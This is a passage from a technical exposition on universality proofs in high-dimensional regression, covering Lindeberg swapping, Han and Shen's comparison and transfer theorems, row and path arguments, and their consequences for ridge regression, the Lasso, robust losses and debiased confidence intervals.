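Most universality proofs replace the actual data with Gaussian data in small steps and add up the changes. Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg introduced this method in 1922 to prove the central limit theorem, and it is easiest to follow for a sum of independent variables.

### Lindeberg's method for a sum

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be independent with mean zero, variance one and finite third moments, and let $g_1,\dots,g_n$ be independent standard Gaussians. Take a function $f$ whose third derivative never exceeds $K$ in absolute value. To compare the average of $f$ at $(x_1+\dots+x_n)/\sqrt n$ with its average at the corresponding Gaussian sum, replace $x_1$ with $g_1$, then $x_2$ with $g_2$, and so on. The sums before and after step $k$ share the part

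$$T_k=\frac{g_1+\dots+g_{k-1}+x_{k+1}+\dots+x_n}{\sqrt n}$$

and differ in a single term. A Taylor expansion around $T_k$ gives

$$f\Big(T_k+\frac{x_k}{\sqrt n}\Big)=f(T_k)+\frac{x_k}{\sqrt n}f'(T_k)+\frac{x_k^2}{2n}f''(T_k)+R_k,\qquad |R_k|\le\frac{K|x_k|^3}{6n^{3/2}} .$$

Since $x_k$ is independent of $T_k$, the expectations of the first three terms depend on $x_k$ only through its mean and variance. They are therefore the same for $g_k$, and only the remainders differ. Each swap changes the expectation by at most a constant times $n^{-3/2}$, so all $n$ swaps together change it by at most

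$$\frac{K}{6\sqrt n}\,\max_k\big(\mathbb E|x_k|^3+\mathbb E|g_k|^3\big).$$

For 100 coin flips with values $\pm1$ and $f(s)=\cos s$, this bound is 0.043. The actual difference is only 0.0005, because a coin flip and a Gaussian both have zero third moment, so the third-order term of the expansion also cancels.

The argument never uses the fact that the quantity inside $f$ is a sum. In 2006 Sourav Chatterjee developed it into a general tool for smooth functions of many independent variables. Suppose two matrices $A$ and $B$ have independent entries with the same means and variances, and let $K_{ij}$ bound the third derivative of a function $F$ in entry $(i,j)$. Swapping one entry at a time then gives

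$$|\mathbb E F(A)-\mathbb E F(B)|\le\frac16\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\big(\mathbb E|A_{ij}|^3+\mathbb E|B_{ij}|^3\big).$$

### From a sum to a minimum

Han and Shen apply this inequality to the minimum of a regression cost. In their scaling the entries of the design matrix $A$ have variance $1/n$, and the error vector $w=\theta-\theta^\star$ has coordinates of order 1. The cost is

$$H(w,A)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi_i\big((Aw)_i\big)+r(\theta^\star+w),$$

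where $\psi_i(v)=\tfrac12(v-\varepsilon_i)^2$ for the squared loss. The matrix has $np$ entries, each with a third absolute moment of order $n^{-3/2}$. In the proportional regime the sum of these moments is of order $\sqrt n$, so the method succeeds if the third derivative in each entry is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$. For a fixed $w$ it is at most of order $1/n$, which is small enough.

The minimum over $w$ need not have a third derivative. For example, the minimum of $a$ and $-a$ is $-|a|$, which has a corner at zero. Han and Shen therefore approximate the minimum by a smooth function.

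The first step is to make the set of candidates finite. Let $S$ be any set of vectors in $\mathbb{R}^p$ whose coordinates all lie between $-L$ and $L$. Dividing this range into intervals of length $\delta$ in every coordinate gives at most $\lceil 2L/\delta\rceil^p$ cells, and the grid $N$ contains one point of $S$ from each cell that $S$ meets. If $\delta = n^{-k}$ with $k$ large enough, the minimum over $N$ is close to the minimum over $S$, because the loss and the penalty are continuous.

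The next step replaces the minimum over the grid with a soft minimum, the counterpart of the soft maximum in the proof of Slepian's lemma,

$$F_\beta(A)=-\frac{1}{n\beta}\log\sum_{w\in N}e^{-n\beta H(w,A)} .$$

The soft minimum is smooth in every entry of $A$ if the losses are smooth. It lies below the minimum over the grid by at most $\log|N|/(n\beta)$, where $|N|$ is the number of grid points. With 10,000 samples, 5,000 features, $L=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, the grid may contain $2000^{5000}$ points, a number with more than 16,000 digits. The two minima still differ by at most $3.8/\beta$, because the logarithm of the number of points grows only slightly faster than $n$.

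### The third derivative

Differentiating the soft minimum produces a weighted average over the grid, in which $w$ has weight proportional to $e^{-n\beta H(w,A)}$. Physicists call this a Gibbs average, written $\langle\cdot\rangle$. Candidates with low cost dominate it when $\beta$ is large. The first two derivatives in entry $(i,j)$ are

$$\partial_{ij}F_\beta=\frac1n\langle w_j\psi_i'\rangle,\qquad
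\partial_{ij}^2F_\beta=\frac1n\Big\{\langle w_j^2\psi_i''\rangle-\beta\big(\langle (w_j\psi_i')^2\rangle-\langle w_j\psi_i'\rangle^2\big)\Big\},$$

with the derivatives of $\psi_i$ evaluated at $(Aw)_i$. Each further differentiation also acts on the weights and brings out another factor $\beta$. If the derivatives of the loss are bounded and $\beta\ge1$, the third derivative is therefore at most a constant times $\beta^2L^3/n$.

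The argument needs the cap $L$ on the coordinates. If the candidates included a vector with $w_1=\sqrt n$ and all other coordinates zero, the bound on the third derivative with respect to each of the $n$ entries of the first column would be of order $\beta^2\sqrt n$. Multiplying this by the $n$ entries and by $n^{-3/2}$ for the third moment gives $\beta^2$, which does not vanish as $n$ grows. A slowly growing cap prevents this by limiting the influence of each entry on the cost.

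For the squared loss, $\psi_i'$ is the residual, which is unbounded, so the proof also has to control Gibbs averages of powers of the loss. These averages are hard to bound directly because the Gibbs weights depend on row $i$. The proof therefore removes the factor $e^{-\beta\psi_i}$ from the weights, which makes them independent of row $i$. This factor gives less weight to candidates with a large loss on sample $i$, so by Chebyshev's association inequality, removing it can only increase the average of any positive power of $\psi_i$. A direct moment calculation then bounds the new average. For the squared loss, this calculation requires the standardised entries to have six finite moments. The absolute and Huber losses have bounded slopes and require only three.

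### Where the rate comes from

A large $\beta$ makes the soft minimum accurate but its third derivative large. Ignoring the cap and constant factors, the two errors are

$$\underbrace{\frac{\log n}{\beta}}_{\text{smoothing}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{np\cdot\frac{\beta^2}{n}\cdot n^{-3/2}\approx\frac{\beta^2}{\sqrt n}}_{\text{swapping}} .$$

They are equal when $\beta=n^{1/6}(\log n)^{1/3}$, and each is then $(\log n)^{2/3}n^{-1/6}$. Including the cap, Han and Shen's theorem for the squared loss states that, for every function $f$ with bounded derivatives up to order three,

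$$\Big|\mathbb E f\Big(\min_{w\in S}H(w,A)\Big)-\mathbb E f\Big(\min_{w\in S}H(w,B)\Big)\Big|\le C\,\frac{L^2(\log n)^{2/3}}{n^{1/6}} .$$

The constant depends on $f$, the ratio $p/n$, the moments of the entries and noise, and the continuity of the penalty. Choosing $f$ as a smooth step shows that the probability that the minimum for $A$ exceeds $z+3\epsilon$ is at most the probability that the minimum for $B$ exceeds $z+\epsilon$, plus an error. For fixed $\epsilon$, this error tends to zero if $L$ grows slowly.

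The set $S$ is arbitrary apart from the cap, and neither the loss nor the penalty has to be convex. High-dimensional central limit theorems also compare maxima over many candidates, but their errors depend on the ratio of the logarithm of the number of candidates to the sample size. Here that ratio does not tend to zero, so those theorems give no useful bound.

The rate $n^{-1/6}$ is slow. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 64 times as many samples. For the absolute loss, the proof first has to smooth the corner, for example by averaging the loss over a small Gaussian shift of size $\rho$. This changes the loss by an amount of order $\rho$ but multiplies the bound on the swapping error by $\rho^{-6}$. Han and Shen get a rate of $n^{-1/42}$, again ignoring logarithms. Their calculation also unnecessarily multiplies the soft-minimum error by $\rho^{-6}$, and just choosing $\beta$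 after $\rho$ would improve the rate to $n^{-1/18}$. In the published version of their paper, they conjecture that the best exponent in their general theorem is $1/2$ instead of $1/6$, so the slow rate probably comes from the proof.

In the earlier absolute-loss example, the training loss for Gaussian features tends to 0.47. The Gaussian error vector points in a uniformly random direction, so its largest coordinate is only of order $\sqrt{\log p}$, and capping the coordinates at that order does not change the limit. The theorem then gives the same limit for coin-flip features, provided the minimum is taken over vectors that satisfy the cap. To remove this restriction, one must show that no vector with a few very large coordinates achieves a lower loss on the coin-flip data.

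### The comparison for min-max problems

The primary problem of the CGMT has a minimum over $w$ and a maximum over $u$. Han and Shen prove a companion theorem for

$$\Phi(A)=\min_{w\in S_w}\max_{u\in S_u}\Big\{\frac1n u^\top Aw+Q(u,w)\Big\},$$

where the coordinates of $w$ lie in $[-L_w,L_w]$ and those of $u$ in $[-L_u,L_u]$. If the entries of $A$ and $B$ have matching means and variances and finite third moments, and $Q$ is sufficiently continuous, then $\mathbb E f(\Phi(A))$ and $\mathbb E f(\Phi(B))$ differ by at most a constant times

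$$\frac{(L_u+L_w)^2(\log n)^{2/3}}{n^{1/6}} .$$

The proof places a soft maximum inside a soft minimum. Entry $(i,j)$ appears here only in the product $u_iA_{ij}w_j$, so the caps on $u$ and $w$ bound all the derivatives, and three moments suffice for every loss. The theorem also holds with the minimum and maximum in the opposite order.

The companion theorem replaces the non-Gaussian matrix $A$ with a Gaussian one, and the CGMT then replaces the Gaussian matrix with two vectors, which gives the auxiliary problem. Only the second replacement needs convexity. The cap on $u$ holds for the absolute and Huber losses because their slopes are bounded. For the squared loss, it requires a bound on the largest residual.

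The theorem also lets us study properties that comparing costs in $w$ alone does not capture. In least squares the maximising $u$ is, up to sign, the residual vector, so restricting $S_u$ lets us test statements about residuals. Han and Shen use this for the residuals of ridge regression and the Lasso, and for the Lasso's vector $X^\top(y-X\hat\theta)/\lambda$, whose entries all lie between $-1$ and $1$.

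### Earlier results for independent entries

Korada and Montanari brought Lindeberg's method to statistical learning in 2011. They proved that the minimum of the Lasso objective is universal when the coefficients lie in a bounded box. The box serves the same purpose as the cap. In 2017 Montanari and Nguyen studied the elastic net, which combines the ridge and Lasso penalties, and Panahi and Hassibi studied least squares with strongly convex penalties and some cases of the Lasso. Panahi and Hassibi's result for ridge coefficients covers certain averages over the coordinates and requires the third and fifth moments of the entries to be zero. Oymak and Tropp's 2018 work on randomised dimension reduction includes noiseless linear inverse problems, where the aim is to recover a structured vector from random measurements.

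Han and Shen build on the derivative calculations of Korada and Montanari and of Oymak and Tropp, so Saeed and Montanari describe Han and Shen's theorem as an improvement of earlier results obtained by the same technique. Han and Shen stress that the earlier methods do not combine with the CGMT in general. Their theorem can be combined with the CGMT because it allows any capped set $S$, and the gap argument for minimisers needs a comparison over such restricted sets.

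### Swapping whole rows

Entry-by-entry swapping fails if the features of a sample depend on each other. Once the first feature is replaced, the Taylor expansion for the second involves its mean and variance given the remaining features, and these need not match the Gaussian values. The samples are still independent, so one can swap whole rows instead.

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, carried this out for features that a neural network layer with random weights computes from Gaussian inputs. Let $a_t$ denote the actual feature vectors and $b_t$ their Gaussian surrogates. With the first $k$ rows already swapped, the minimum of the total cost is

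$$\Phi_k=\min_\theta\Big\{\sum_{t\le k}\ell_t\Big(\frac{b_t^\top\theta}{\sqrt p}\Big)+\sum_{t>k}\ell_t\Big(\frac{a_t^\top\theta}{\sqrt p}\Big)+\sum_{j=1}^p h(\theta_j)\Big\},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss for the label of sample $t$ and $h$ is the penalty. The problems for $\Phi_{k-1}$ and $\Phi_k$ differ only in row $k$. Leaving this row out gives a common problem with minimum $\Phi_{\setminus k}$, minimiser $\theta_{\setminus k}$ and Hessian $H_{\setminus k}$ at the minimiser.

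Adding a row $r$ back is the leave-one-out step that explained the training scores in the previous section. With the same quadratic approximation around $\theta_{\setminus k}$, the new minimum value is approximately

$$\Phi_{\setminus k}+e_{\ell_k}(s;\gamma),\qquad s=\frac{r^\top\theta_{\setminus k}}{\sqrt p},\qquad \gamma=\frac{r^\top H_{\setminus k}^{-1}r}{p},$$

with $e_{\ell_k}$ the Moreau envelope of the loss. A high-dimensional minimisation has thus become a function of two numbers. For both kinds of row, $\gamma$ is close to the same constant. The score $s$ is nearly Gaussian, since $r$ is independent of $\theta_{\setminus k}$, and Hu and Lu prove a central limit theorem for it jointly with the variable that determines the label.

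Each swap therefore changes the expected total cost by at most $1/\sqrt p$, up to powers of $\log p$. After division by $p$, the changes from all $n$ swaps add up to at most about $1/\sqrt p$. The resulting theorem is that $\Phi_0/p$, the training error for the actual features, converges in probability to a constant if and only if $\Phi_n/p$, the training error for the surrogate, converges in probability to the same constant.

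The quadratic approximation is accurate only if one row barely moves the minimiser, and here strong convexity enters. Suppose the common cost grows at least as fast as $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_{\setminus k}\|^2$ away from its minimum, and let $\theta_r$ be the minimiser once row $r$ is back. The cost at $\theta_r$ cannot exceed the cost at $\theta_{\setminus k}$, and the loss is non-negative, so

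$$\frac\lambda2\|\theta_r-\theta_{\setminus k}\|^2\le\ell_k(s).$$

Changing one sample moves the minimiser by a distance of order 1, while the minimiser's length is of order $\sqrt p$. This bound relies on strong convexity. If a cost has two distant local minima with almost equal values, changing one sample can move the minimiser from one to the other while leaving the minimum value nearly unchanged.

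The central limit theorem also needs $\theta_{\setminus k}$ to be delocalised. Hu and Lu prove this by showing that, with high probability over the random weights, the squared largest coordinate of every minimiser along the path averages at most a power of $\log p$. Their argument requires several smoothness conditions. In particular, both the loss and the penalty must have third derivatives, which excludes the absolute and Huber losses and the elastic net.

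### A continuous path without convexity

When Saeed and Montanari first presented their work in 2022, Hu and Lu's theorem was, by their account, the only universality proof for this kind of minimisation that went beyond independent entries. Saeed and Montanari remove the convexity assumption by bounding the change in the minimum without following the minimiser.

Let the actual data $X$ and the surrogate $G$ have mean zero, and take them to be independent of each other. Saeed and Montanari change all rows at once along the path

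$$U_t=\sin(t)\,X+\cos(t)\,G,\qquad 0\le t\le\frac\pi2 ,$$

which starts at $G$ and ends at $X$. The covariance stays the same throughout, because $\sin^2t+\cos^2t=1$. Up to a change of time, this is the path that proved Slepian's lemma.

As in the proof for independent entries, a soft minimum over a finite grid replaces the minimum. Write $u$ for a row of $U_t$ and $\tilde u=\cos(t)x-\sin(t)g$ for its derivative in $t$. The derivative of the soft minimum is an average over the rows of

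$$\big\langle \ell'(u^\top\theta)\,\tilde u^\top\theta\big\rangle .$$

If $x$ were Gaussian, $u$ and $\tilde u$ would be uncorrelated and hence independent. For a fixed $\theta$ the expectation of the product would then be zero. But the Gibbs weights also depend on $u$, so the proof separates out that dependence. With $\langle\cdot\rangle_0$ for the Gibbs average that omits this sample, the expression equals

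$$\frac{\big\langle \ell'(u^\top\theta)\,(\tilde u^\top\theta)\,e^{-\beta\ell(u^\top\theta)}\big\rangle_0}{\big\langle e^{-\beta\ell(u^\top\theta)}\big\rangle_0} .$$

The weights are now independent of the row. The remaining obstacle is the denominator. It depends on the projections of $u$ onto exponentially many grid vectors, so a central limit theorem for any fixed number of projections does not apply.

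Saeed and Montanari approximate the reciprocal by a polynomial. The denominator $D$ lies between 0 and 1 because the loss is non-negative, so

$$\frac1D\approx\sum_{l=0}^M(1-D)^l,\qquad\text{with error}\quad\frac{(1-D)^{M+1}}{D}.$$

At $D=0.5$, a polynomial of degree 9 has an error of 0.002. At $D=0.1$, bringing the error below 0.001 takes degree 87. The degree does not depend on $n$, which is the property that matters. Subgaussian tails make very small values of $D$ rare enough to contribute little.

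The polynomial helps because a power of an average is an average over independent copies. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_j$ are independent draws from the Gibbs weights, then

$$D^j=\Big\langle e^{-\beta\ell(u^\top\theta_1)-\dots-\beta\ell(u^\top\theta_j)}\Big\rangle_0 .$$

Every term now contains a fixed number of projections. The candidates lie in a domain of Gaussianity, where single projections are uniformly close to Gaussian. This domain is symmetric and convex, so it contains every linear combination of its vectors after suitable rescaling, and several projections are therefore jointly close to Gaussian. Each term has expectation zero when $x$ is replaced with a Gaussian vector, so the derivative along the path vanishes in the limit. Integrating over $t$ shows that the two soft minima have the same limiting behaviour.

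The proof must take its limits in a fixed order. First $n$ tends to infinity with the grid, $\beta$ and the polynomial's degree held fixed. Then the polynomial approximation becomes exact, followed by the soft minimum and finally the grid. The theorem therefore gives no convergence rate. It covers non-convex losses and non-convex candidate sets, and extends to losses that depend on a fixed number of projections of each sample, as in a network with a few trainable hidden units. Bandeira and Maillard later used the technique for an approximate version of an open problem on fitting an ellipsoid through random points.

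### What each proof assumes

The three training-loss theorems use different assumptions for similar purposes. All three work in the proportional regime, which limits the number of swaps and the size of the grid.

| Purpose | Entry swap | Row swap | Continuous path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate one step from the rest | Independent entries | Independent rows | Independent, identically distributed rows |
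| Make the leading terms agree | Equal means and variances | Gaussian inputs, random Gaussian weights and a smooth, odd activation function | Candidates in a domain of Gaussianity |
| Bound the remaining terms | Three to six moments, a cap on coordinates, and a loss with smooth approximations | Three derivatives of loss and penalty, with growth bounds | Subgaussian projections and noise, and growth bounds on the loss |
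| Control the effect on the minimum | Soft minimum | Convex loss and strongly convex penalty | Soft minimum |
| Pass to a finite grid | Cap on coordinates, continuous loss and penalty | No grid needed | Bounded candidate set, locally Lipschitz loss and penalty |
| Error bound, without logarithms | $n^{-1/6}$ for squared loss | $n^{-1/2}$ | None |

For features with variance 1 and parameter vectors of bounded length, the two theorems without convexity also differ in how evenly a candidate must spread its length over the coordinates. For the squared loss, the error bound of the entry swap tends to zero only if the largest coordinate stays below roughly $n^{-5/12}$. The path argument allows any cap on the largest coordinate that tends to zero, however slowly, when the entries are independent and subgaussian. The entry swap, however, also covers heavier-tailed entries with only six finite moments.

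## From equal optimal values to equal estimators

The comparison inequalities show that a regression objective has nearly the same minimum for non-Gaussian features as for Gaussian ones. A statistician usually wants more than the minimum, such as the distance between the fitted coefficients and the true ones. The CGMT analysis obtains such information by comparing the minimum over all parameter vectors with the minimum over an excluded set. Han and Shen show that the same comparison works for non-Gaussian data if no coordinate of the estimation error is too large.

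### The transfer theorem

As in the comparison inequality, the entries of the design matrix $A$ are independent with variance $1/n$, and $H(w,A)$ is the cost of an error vector $w=\theta-\theta^\star$. Let $G$ be the Gaussian counterpart of $A$, and let $\hat w_A$ and $\hat w_G$ minimise $H(w,A)$ and $H(w,G)$. The aim is to show that $\hat w_A$ lies outside a set $S$, for instance the set of all $w$ whose mean squared coordinate differs from the Gaussian limit by at least 0.1.

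The theorem has two assumptions, with constants $d$, $\delta>0$ and $L\ge1$ and a small probability $q$:

- For Gaussian data, $\min_w H(w,G)<d+\delta$ and $\min_{w\in S}H(w,G)>d+2\delta$, each with probability at least $1-q$.
- Each of $\hat w_A$ and $\hat w_G$ has all its coordinates between $-L$ and $L$ with probability at least $1-q$.

The conclusion is that

$$\mathbb P(\hat w_A\in S)\le 4q+C\max(1,\delta^{-3})\,r(L),$$

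where $r(L)$ is the error of the comparison inequality. For the squared loss it is $L^2(\log n)^{2/3}n^{-1/6}$.

The proof is short. Let $B$ be the cube of vectors with all coordinates between $-L$ and $L$. For Gaussian data, the minimum over $B$ is below $d+\delta$ with probability at least $1-2q$, because $\hat w_G$ usually lies in $B$. The minimum over $S\cap B$ is above $d+2\delta$ with probability at least $1-q$, because shrinking a set can only raise the minimum. Both $B$ and $S\cap B$ respect the cap on coordinates, so the comparison inequality applies to each. Up to its error, it gives

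$$\min_{w\in B}H(w,A)<d+\tfrac32\delta<\min_{w\in S\cap B}H(w,A)$$

with probability at least $1-3q$. When this holds, no minimiser over $B$ lies in $S$. The last $q$ covers the event that $\hat w_A$ lies outside $B$. The factor $\delta^{-3}$ appears because the comparison inequality works with smooth functions. A smooth step that climbs from 0 to 1 within a distance of $\delta/2$ has a third derivative of order $\delta^{-3}$.

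The CGMT suits this theorem because its argument for minimisers proves these two inequalities for the auxiliary problem and then transfers them to the Gaussian primary problem. A technique that tracks the estimator directly, such as the analysis of a message-passing algorithm, can show that $\hat w_G$ lies outside $S$ without showing how much higher the objective is on $S$. If that difference shrank to zero, replacing $G$ by $A$ could reverse the order of the two minima.

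The bound establishes the limit but gives no useful accuracy at realistic sample sizes. In the earlier ridge example with $\lambda=1$, the squared error per coordinate tends to 0.562 for Gaussian features. To confine the error to within 0.1 of this value, we can use the gap of about 0.001 that the strong convexity of the penalty guarantees. With $\delta=0.001$, the factor $\delta^{-3}$ is $10^9$, and $n^{1/6}$ reaches that size only at $n=10^{54}$.

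Simulations by Han and Shen, with 1,200 samples and 1,500 features and averaged over 50 repetitions, are far more encouraging. The errors of ridge regression and the Lasso matched the Gaussian predictions even when design entries and noise followed a Student $t$ distribution with 3.5 degrees of freedom, whose fourth moment is infinite. The agreement gradually broke down as the degrees of freedom fell towards 2.5.

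### Bounds on single coordinates

The gap concerns only Gaussian data, so the one fact to prove about the actual data is the bound on the coordinates of $\hat w_A$. Han and Shen obtain it from a leave-one-out argument over the columns of $A$. For ridge regression, multiply the cost by $n$ and call it

$$F(w)=\tfrac12\|Aw-\varepsilon\|^2+\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta^\star+w\|^2 .$$

Write $\hat w$ for its minimiser, and let $\hat w^{(j)}$ minimise $F$ subject to $w_j=0$, which holds coefficient $j$ at its true value. At $\hat w^{(j)}$ all partial derivatives of $F$ vanish except the one in coordinate $j$, which equals

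$$g_j=A_j^\top\big(A\hat w^{(j)}-\varepsilon\big)+\lambda\theta^\star_j ,$$

where $A_j$ is column $j$. Since $F$ is strongly convex,

$$F(\hat w)\ge F(\hat w^{(j)})+g_j\hat w_j+\tfrac\lambda2\hat w_j^2 .$$

The left-hand side is at most $F(\hat w^{(j)})$, because $\hat w$ minimises $F$. Hence $|\hat w_j|\le2|g_j|/\lambda$.

It remains to show that $g_j$ is small. The vector $A\hat w^{(j)}-\varepsilon$ does not involve column $j$, so it is independent of $A_j$. Its squared length is of order $n$, because $F(\hat w^{(j)})\le F(0)$. The product of the two vectors is therefore a sum of independent terms with a total variance of order 1. For subgaussian entries it exceeds $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-ct^2}$. The largest of the $p$ products exceeds $t$ with probability at most $2pe^{-ct^2}$, which is tiny once $t$ is a large multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$. With high probability,

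$$\max_j|\hat w_j|\le K\sqrt{\log n}+2\max_j|\theta_j^\star| .$$

Without the independence, we would know only that $\|\hat w\|$ is of order $\sqrt n$, so a single coordinate could be that large. With 10,000 samples, $\sqrt n$ is 100, while $\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 3.

Leaving out rows gives a similar bound on predictions. Let $\hat w^{[i]}$ be the fit without sample $i$, whose row is $a_i$. Han and Shen show that putting the sample back changes the whole vector of predictions by at most

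$$\|A(\hat w-\hat w^{[i]})\|\le2\big(|\varepsilon_i|+|a_i^\top\hat w^{[i]}|\big).$$

The row $a_i$ is independent of $\hat w^{[i]}$, so the second term is of order 1 for a typical sample and at most of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ for all samples. The same is true of subgaussian noise. All entries of $A\hat w$ and all residuals are therefore at most of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. For the squared loss, this gives the bound on $u$ that the min-max comparison requires.

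The Lasso penalty is not strongly convex, so the curvature has to come from the loss. If $v$ is the difference between two fits, one needs $\|Av\|^2$ to be at least a constant times $\|v\|^2$. When $p>n$ this fails for some $v$, since $A$ sends certain directions to zero, but it holds for vectors with few non-zero coordinates. A large penalty makes the fits sparse. At each non-zero coefficient, the corresponding entry of $A^\top(y-A\hat\theta)$ equals $\pm\lambda$. If there are $s$ such coefficients, then

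$$\lambda^2s\le\|A^\top(y-A\hat\theta)\|^2\le\|A\|^2\|y\|^2 ,$$

where $\|A\|$ is the largest singular value. The right-hand side is of order $n$, so a large enough constant $\lambda$ keeps $s$ below any chosen fraction of $n$. For this reason the Lasso theorem requires $\lambda\ge K_0\max(1,\sigma)$ when there are fewer samples than features. If $n$ exceeds $p$ by a fixed percentage, $\|Av\|^2$ is large enough for every $v$ and any $\lambda>0$ will do.

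Robust regression combines a convex loss of bounded slope with a ridge penalty. The column argument now gives

$$|\hat w_j|\le\frac2\lambda\Big|\sum_{i=1}^nA_{ij}\,\psi'(r_i)\Big|+2|\theta^\star_j| ,$$

where $\psi'$ is the derivative of the loss and $r_i$ are the residuals of the fit with coefficient $j$ held at its true value. However wild the noise, $\psi'(r_i)$ stays bounded, so the bound needs no moment of the noise.

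Han and Shen also drop the subgaussian assumption on the features here. If the standardised entries of $A$ have $k$ finite moments, then $\mathbb E|\hat w_j|^k$ is bounded, and the largest coordinate exceeds $L$ with probability at most a constant times $p/L^k$. The cap $L$ must therefore grow faster than $n^{1/k}$, but the comparison error for robust losses vanishes only if $L$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/6}$. Both conditions can hold only if $k>6$, so the theorem assumes slightly more than six moments.

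### Results for three estimators

Every property of the Gaussian estimator that has a gap in the cost now carries over to designs with independent entries of mean zero and equal variance, under these conditions:

| Estimator | Design entries | Noise | Penalty | Error bound, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Subgaussian | Subgaussian | Any $\lambda>0$ | $n^{-1/6}$ |
| Lasso | Subgaussian | Subgaussian | $\lambda\ge K_0\max(1,\sigma)$, or any $\lambda>0$ if $n\ge(1+c)p$ | $n^{-1/6}$ |
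| Robust loss with ridge penalty | $6+a$ moments, $0<a<1$ | No moment condition | Any $\lambda>0$ | $n^{-a/500}$ |

The rate for robust losses is a formality. Even with $a$ close to 1, halving the bound takes about $2^{500}$ times as many samples.

For ridge regression the bound also contains the square of the largest true coefficient, which must therefore stay below roughly $n^{1/12}$. This condition is not necessary, because the earlier ridge example with a single non-zero coefficient has a universal limiting test error even though that coefficient equals $\sqrt p$ in the present scaling. The Lasso theorem has no such condition, because soft-thresholding moves a large coefficient by a bounded amount, whereas ridge regression shrinks it in proportion to its size. The error $\hat w$ has to be delocalised, but $\hat\theta$ itself may have large coordinates.

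Han and Shen apply the theorem to whole distributions by taking a 1-Lipschitz function $g$ and letting $S$ contain every $w$ for which $g(w/\sqrt n)$ is far from its Gaussian limit. For each such $g$, the CGMT gives the required gap between the minimum over $S$ and the overall minimum. For ridge regression and the Lasso, the fitted coefficients and the residuals therefore follow the limiting laws derived earlier for Gaussian features.

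The number of non-zero Lasso coefficients needs an extra step, because a coefficient can be tiny without being zero and no continuous function distinguishes the two cases. The distribution of the coefficients gives only a lower bound on this number. For the upper bound, Han and Shen use the vector $A^\top(y-A\hat\theta)/\lambda$, which must equal $\pm1$ wherever a coefficient is non-zero, so the number of non-zero coefficients is at most the number of entries near $\pm1$. As a result, the estimate $\hat\tau$ of the Lasso's test error, which combines the training residual with the number of non-zero coefficients, remains consistent for non-Gaussian data.

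For robust losses, Han and Shen combine their theorem with the 2016 analysis of Thrampoulidis and colleagues to obtain the limiting estimation error. El Karoui's earlier proofs of universality for robust regression required features with exponential moments and a loss with a Lipschitz second derivative, which excludes the absolute and Huber losses. Han and Shen's theorem covers both losses, but only with a ridge penalty, so it does not apply to the earlier absolute-loss example, which has no penalty. In 2022, Han and Shen described the case without a penalty as open, except for strongly convex losses with a sufficiently regular second derivative.

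### Noise with infinite variance

Agiropoulos (2026), in *The Conjugate Domain Dichotomy*, studies noise with $\mathbb P(|\varepsilon_i|>t)\approx ct^{-\alpha}$ for large $t$ and $1<\alpha<2$. Such noise has a finite mean but an infinite variance, as in some models of financial returns and insurance claims. One can measure its effect by clipping the noise at $n^{1/\alpha}$, which gives a variance of about

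$$\frac{2c}{2-\alpha}\,n^{(2-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1.5$ and $c=1$, this is 86 for 10,000 samples and 400 for a million.

Whether an estimator can handle such noise depends on the conjugate of its loss. In the min-max form of the problem, each sample has its own variable $u_i$, and the noise enters through the average of $u_i\varepsilon_i$. The conjugates of the absolute and Huber losses are finite only for $|u_i|\le1$, so this average is at most the average of $|\varepsilon_i|$, which converges. For the squared loss, the best $u_i$ grows with $\varepsilon_i$, and the average behaves like that of $\varepsilon_i^2$, which diverges. If a convex loss is finite everywhere and grows at most linearly, its slopes are bounded, and so is the range of $u_i$. Agiropoulos writes "at least linearly", which would wrongly include the squared loss.

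For ridge regression, which uses the squared loss, the fixed-point equations give an error that grows in proportion to the noise variance $\sigma^2$ when the penalty $\lambda$ is fixed. When $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$, the estimate shrinks to zero and the error per coordinate tends to the mean squared coefficient $\rho^2$. If such a penalty pulls the estimate towards a prior guess instead of zero, the error tends to that of the guess. Agiropoulos also states that the error diverges for every penalty that grows more slowly than $\sigma^2$. This is too strong, because for large $\lambda$ the error is about $\rho^2+\sigma^2/\lambda^2$, which stays bounded if $\lambda$ grows as fast as $\sigma$.

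This work uses universality only to replace the actual features with Gaussian ones; the noise keeps its own distribution. Agiropoulos announces an extension from Gaussian to subgaussian designs by checking the conditions of Saeed and Montanari. Their theorem as stated also assumes subgaussian noise, so the extension needs a further argument. Han and Shen's theorem on robust losses already covers noise with infinite variance, or even without a finite mean, when the design has independent entries and the penalty is ridge.

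### Confidence intervals from the debiased Lasso

The Lasso pulls its estimates towards zero, so an interval centred on $\hat\theta_j$ would be in the wrong place. The debiased Lasso adds a correction:

$$\hat\theta^{\mathrm d}=\hat\theta+\frac{A^\top(y-A\hat\theta)}{1-\|\hat\theta\|_0/n},$$

where $\|\hat\theta\|_0$ counts the non-zero coefficients. To see why it works, write $x_j=\theta^\star_j+\tau Z_j$ for the noisy observation of coefficient $j$ in the Gaussian limit. The Lasso coefficient behaves like the soft-thresholded value $\eta(x_j;t)$. Entry $j$ of $A^\top(y-A\hat\theta)$ behaves like $(\beta/\tau)(x_j-\eta(x_j;t))$, and the denominator tends to $\beta/\tau$. The correction thus restores what soft-thresholding removed and leaves $x_j$. An approximate 95 per cent interval is

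$$\hat\theta^{\mathrm d}_j\pm1.96\,\hat\tau .$$

In the earlier Lasso example with a sparse signal, $\tau$ is about 1.09 and each interval extends 2.14 to either side. About 83 per cent of the non-zero coefficients have intervals that exclude zero.

Han and Shen prove that, under the conditions of the Lasso theorem, the share of the $p$ intervals that contain their true coefficient converges to the nominal level. By their account, this was the first justification of the method for non-Gaussian designs in the proportional regime. Each interval depends on the sum of a Lasso coefficient and its correction, so separate limits for the two do not suffice. The proof connects them through the optimality condition, which fixes the numerator of the correction at $\pm\lambda$ wherever the coefficient is non-zero.

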